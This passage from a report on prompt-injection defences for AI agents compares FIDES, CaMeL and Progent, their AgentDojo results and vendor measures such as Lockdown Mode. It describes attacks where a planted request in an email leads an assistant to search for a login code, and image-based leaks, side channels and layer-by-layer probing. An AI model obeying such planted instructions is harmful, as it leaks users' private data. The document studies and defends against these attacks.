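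Everything the model writes gets the label of the whole conversation, because the program can't determine which parts influenced the answer. This is safe but often too strict. Once the assistant has read the supplier's email, the integrity rule would also block an innocent request from Anna to pay an invoice.

Costa and colleagues normally apply the rules only when the model uses a tool, such as sending a message, and treat replies to the user as harmless. That assumption fails in a chat program that displays images, because displaying a reply can trigger a request. They note that a developer can check replies too, and such a program would have to.

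### FIDES

Costa and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft to reduce how often the rules block legitimate work. It keeps untrusted text away from the planner, the model that decides which tools to use. FIDES would handle Anna's request like this:

1. The program stores the email's text in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable.
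3. The program stores the summary in a new variable with the email's labels.
4. The planner tells the program to display that variable, which it should do as plain text.

The planner never reads the planted request, so it doesn't look for the login code. The second model reads the request but can't access the inbox or the network. It could still write a false or empty summary. This division between two models comes from Willison's earlier "dual LLM" design.

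Some tasks require the planner to use information from the email, such as whether it contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, which limits the email's influence on the plan to one bit. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source but reject free text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. These are the results with GPT-4o. The average gives the four environments equal weight, and the attack counts exclude cases the researchers found the benchmark had scored incorrectly.

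| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, without rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
| Basic, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES, without rules | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

The paper's headline claim that FIDES completes 8% more tasks is relative to the basic planner under the same rules. FIDES's completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected planner's. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic planner with rules doubled to 16 points. Some failures were intended, since many banking tasks involve following instructions in a file, which the rules are supposed to prevent.

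No attacks succeeded, but that result depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack could come from a field they had wrongly trusted. A company doesn't have a list of the fields attackers will use. Narisetty and colleagues consider label assignment under-specified in every system they surveyed. They add that FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it, rather than refusing by default.

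FIDES also does not stop covert channels. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that private data does not flow directly into a public place, and they acknowledge that someone who sees the order of the agent's actions may still learn something. Preventing that would mean banning almost every outside request once the agent had read anything private.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also separates planning from reading. The main model turns the user's request into a short program before any outside text arrives. For Anna's request, a simplified version would be:

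```
email = latest_email(sender="supplier")
summary = second_model("Summarise this", email)
display(summary)
```

The planted request can change the summary but cannot add a line of code that searches the inbox. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the second model converts outside text into structured data, which the system tags with its origin. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the call's arguments and allows or refuses it.

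Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. CaMeL's loss of 7 points is hard to compare directly with FIDES's loss of 34, because CaMeL's figure comes from a newer model, o3, and the two systems enforce different policies.

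Rahman and Kim tried a design like CaMeL's on Llama 3.1 8B. None of 210 attacks leaked the secret, and the model produced a good summary in 9 of 10 runs on clean pages. The model that read the page never had the secret, so it could not have leaked it. The task was also easy for this design, because the plan did not depend on what the page said.

Plans often depend on what the assistant finds, but Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan. Costa and colleagues, using a broader definition, classify over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks as dependent on the data. Under either definition, a defence can score well on much of AgentDojo by keeping to its first plan.

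Li and colleagues built a harder benchmark of 60 tasks. Every task requires replanning and includes helpful instructions from outside, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. An agent defended by CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended one. The benchmark probably overstates the loss in performance for a mail assistant that mostly writes summaries, but it is a fairer test for an agent that shops or manages software projects.

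CaMeL's other weaknesses include:

- **The user's request:** Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that CaMeL trusts whatever the user enters. If the user pastes text from a hostile website, the main model reads the planted instructions directly.
- **Side channels:** Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working leaks themselves, one of which uses an error that the attacker triggers. Tallam and Miller's complaint that CaMeL omits side channels is therefore wrong, although the leaks are real.
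- **Single-step policies:** *CaMeLoT* criticises the policies as "temporally local". A policy that looks at one call at a time is a poor way to enforce a limit on a whole session, such as a maximum number of requests.

Neither CaMeL nor FIDES has yet had the independent, adaptive testing that broke so many detectors. Narisetty and colleagues tested a related system, Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model helps to write. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to fool the rule-writing model succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers, whose company builds security tools for agents, tried only one type of adaptive attack on a small model and caution that the attack may have been weak.

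### What OpenAI, Microsoft and Google deploy

OpenAI's strictest setting, Lockdown Mode, removes ways to send data out rather than trying to recognise an attack. OpenAI launched it in February 2026 on a limited range of plans, including ChatGPT Enterprise, according to Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). In June, OpenAI extended it to personal accounts, including free ones, as Chowdhry (2026) reports in *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks*.

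The setting limits browsing to cached pages and stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web or downloading files for analysis. It also stops users from granting network access to code written in Canvas. Users can still upload files and generate images. OpenAI says planted instructions can still reach the model, such as through an uploaded file, and make its answer wrong. OpenAI does not guarantee that the setting will prevent every data leak.

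Lockdown Mode does not change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. In company-managed workspaces, it also doesn't switch off every connected app. Administrators must choose which apps to permit, and OpenAI advises against allowing any action whose effects an outsider might see. Administrators are in effect applying the confidentiality rule by hand, to whole apps rather than individual pieces of data.

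In its 2025 account, Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. The company says it blocked the markdown image leak deterministically after Rehberger's report and looked for variants. A year later, SearchLeak again leaked data through an image, so that guarantee did not cover every case.

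Microsoft also lets customers label sensitive files and prevent Copilot from summarising them, which keeps those files from the model. Microsoft lists FIDES under research, not among its current product defences.

In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that Google controls user confirmations, address checks and rules for combining tools through one central policy engine. Google can change these settings faster than it can retrain a model. Neither Gavish's post nor Google's 2025 account mentions CaMeL.

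### Do several layers multiply safety?

All three companies recommend combining several safeguards. The simplest argument for this is that if each of two layers misses 5% of attacks, an attack gets past both only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. This is correct only if the failures are independent. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If both layers miss exactly the same attacks, the second factor is 100% and the pair still misses 5%.

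A shared component can bring the result close to that. Suppose each layer misses 5% of attacks overall, and all the layers use the same parser. The parser misreads 2% of attacks, so every layer misses those. The layers' other failures are independent.

| Number of layers | Missed if all failures are independent | Missed with the shared parser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.09% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.003% |

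With the shared parser, a third layer catches almost no additional attacks, and even a hundred layers would miss 2%. A shared allowlist has the same effect. If an output filter and a CSP both approve a host that fetches outside addresses, both let the attack through.

Defences inside the model all depend on the same model, so one weakness can defeat several of them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports that very long inputs overcame both marks around outside text and instructions that ranked one source above another. Several defences also depend on Google's policy engine, so one faulty setting could weaken them all. Having one place to correct a mistake may be worth that risk, but Google should not count those defences as fully independent.

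Multiplying the layers' failure rates can also mislead when the layers fail for unrelated reasons, as they did in EchoLeak, because an attacker can look for a way past each one. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past a layer, the attacker needs 20 attempts on average. Getting past two independent layers takes an average of 400 attempts if the attacker learns only whether the whole attack worked, but only about 40 if the attacker can test each layer separately and then combine the results. A company can make this harder by not revealing which layer blocked an attempt.

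A company can measure how much a second layer adds by testing it on the attacks that got past the first. Suppose each layer misses 5% of attacks on its own, but the second misses 20% of those that got past the first. Together they miss 5% × 20% = 1% of attacks, four times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent. Google does a similar test by simulating attacks on its products with and without a particular defence. These results apply only to the attacks in the test.

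Safeguards are more likely to fail separately if they use different code and different information. For example, a rule based on who may read the data complements a check on the address, because a mistake in the address allowlist doesn't change the data's label. Removing outside images complements both the rule and the address check.

### The cost in usefulness

An assistant that summarises mail needs no outside images and rarely needs the network, so its developer can remove both with little loss of function. A research agent can't work without the network, and the designs that protect it best also prevent it from finishing many tasks. Users who find a safe product too limited may turn to one with fewer safeguards.

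OpenAI argues that users should be able to accept some risk. Its *Elevated Risk labels* describes how it marks features whose network risks the industry has not yet fully addressed. For example, a developer who wants Codex to look up documentation online sees an explanation of the danger on the settings page before turning on network access. OpenAI's standard warranties don't cover the labelled features, so the customer takes on more of the risk. OpenAI may remove a label when safeguards improve.

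This is reasonable for a programmer working on public code, who has little to lose from a leak. Tallam and Miller similarly propose matching controls to risk, with several tiers of access. A user can do this with Lockdown Mode by turning it off for one chat that contains nothing private and leaving it on for the rest.

The argument is weaker when the data belongs to someone else. An employee who turns on a risky feature may expose customers' records and colleagues' messages without their consent. The company should make that decision, as it can in managed workspaces, where administrators choose who must use Lockdown Mode. A personal inbox also contains other people's emails, but the account holder alone decides whether to turn on the feature.
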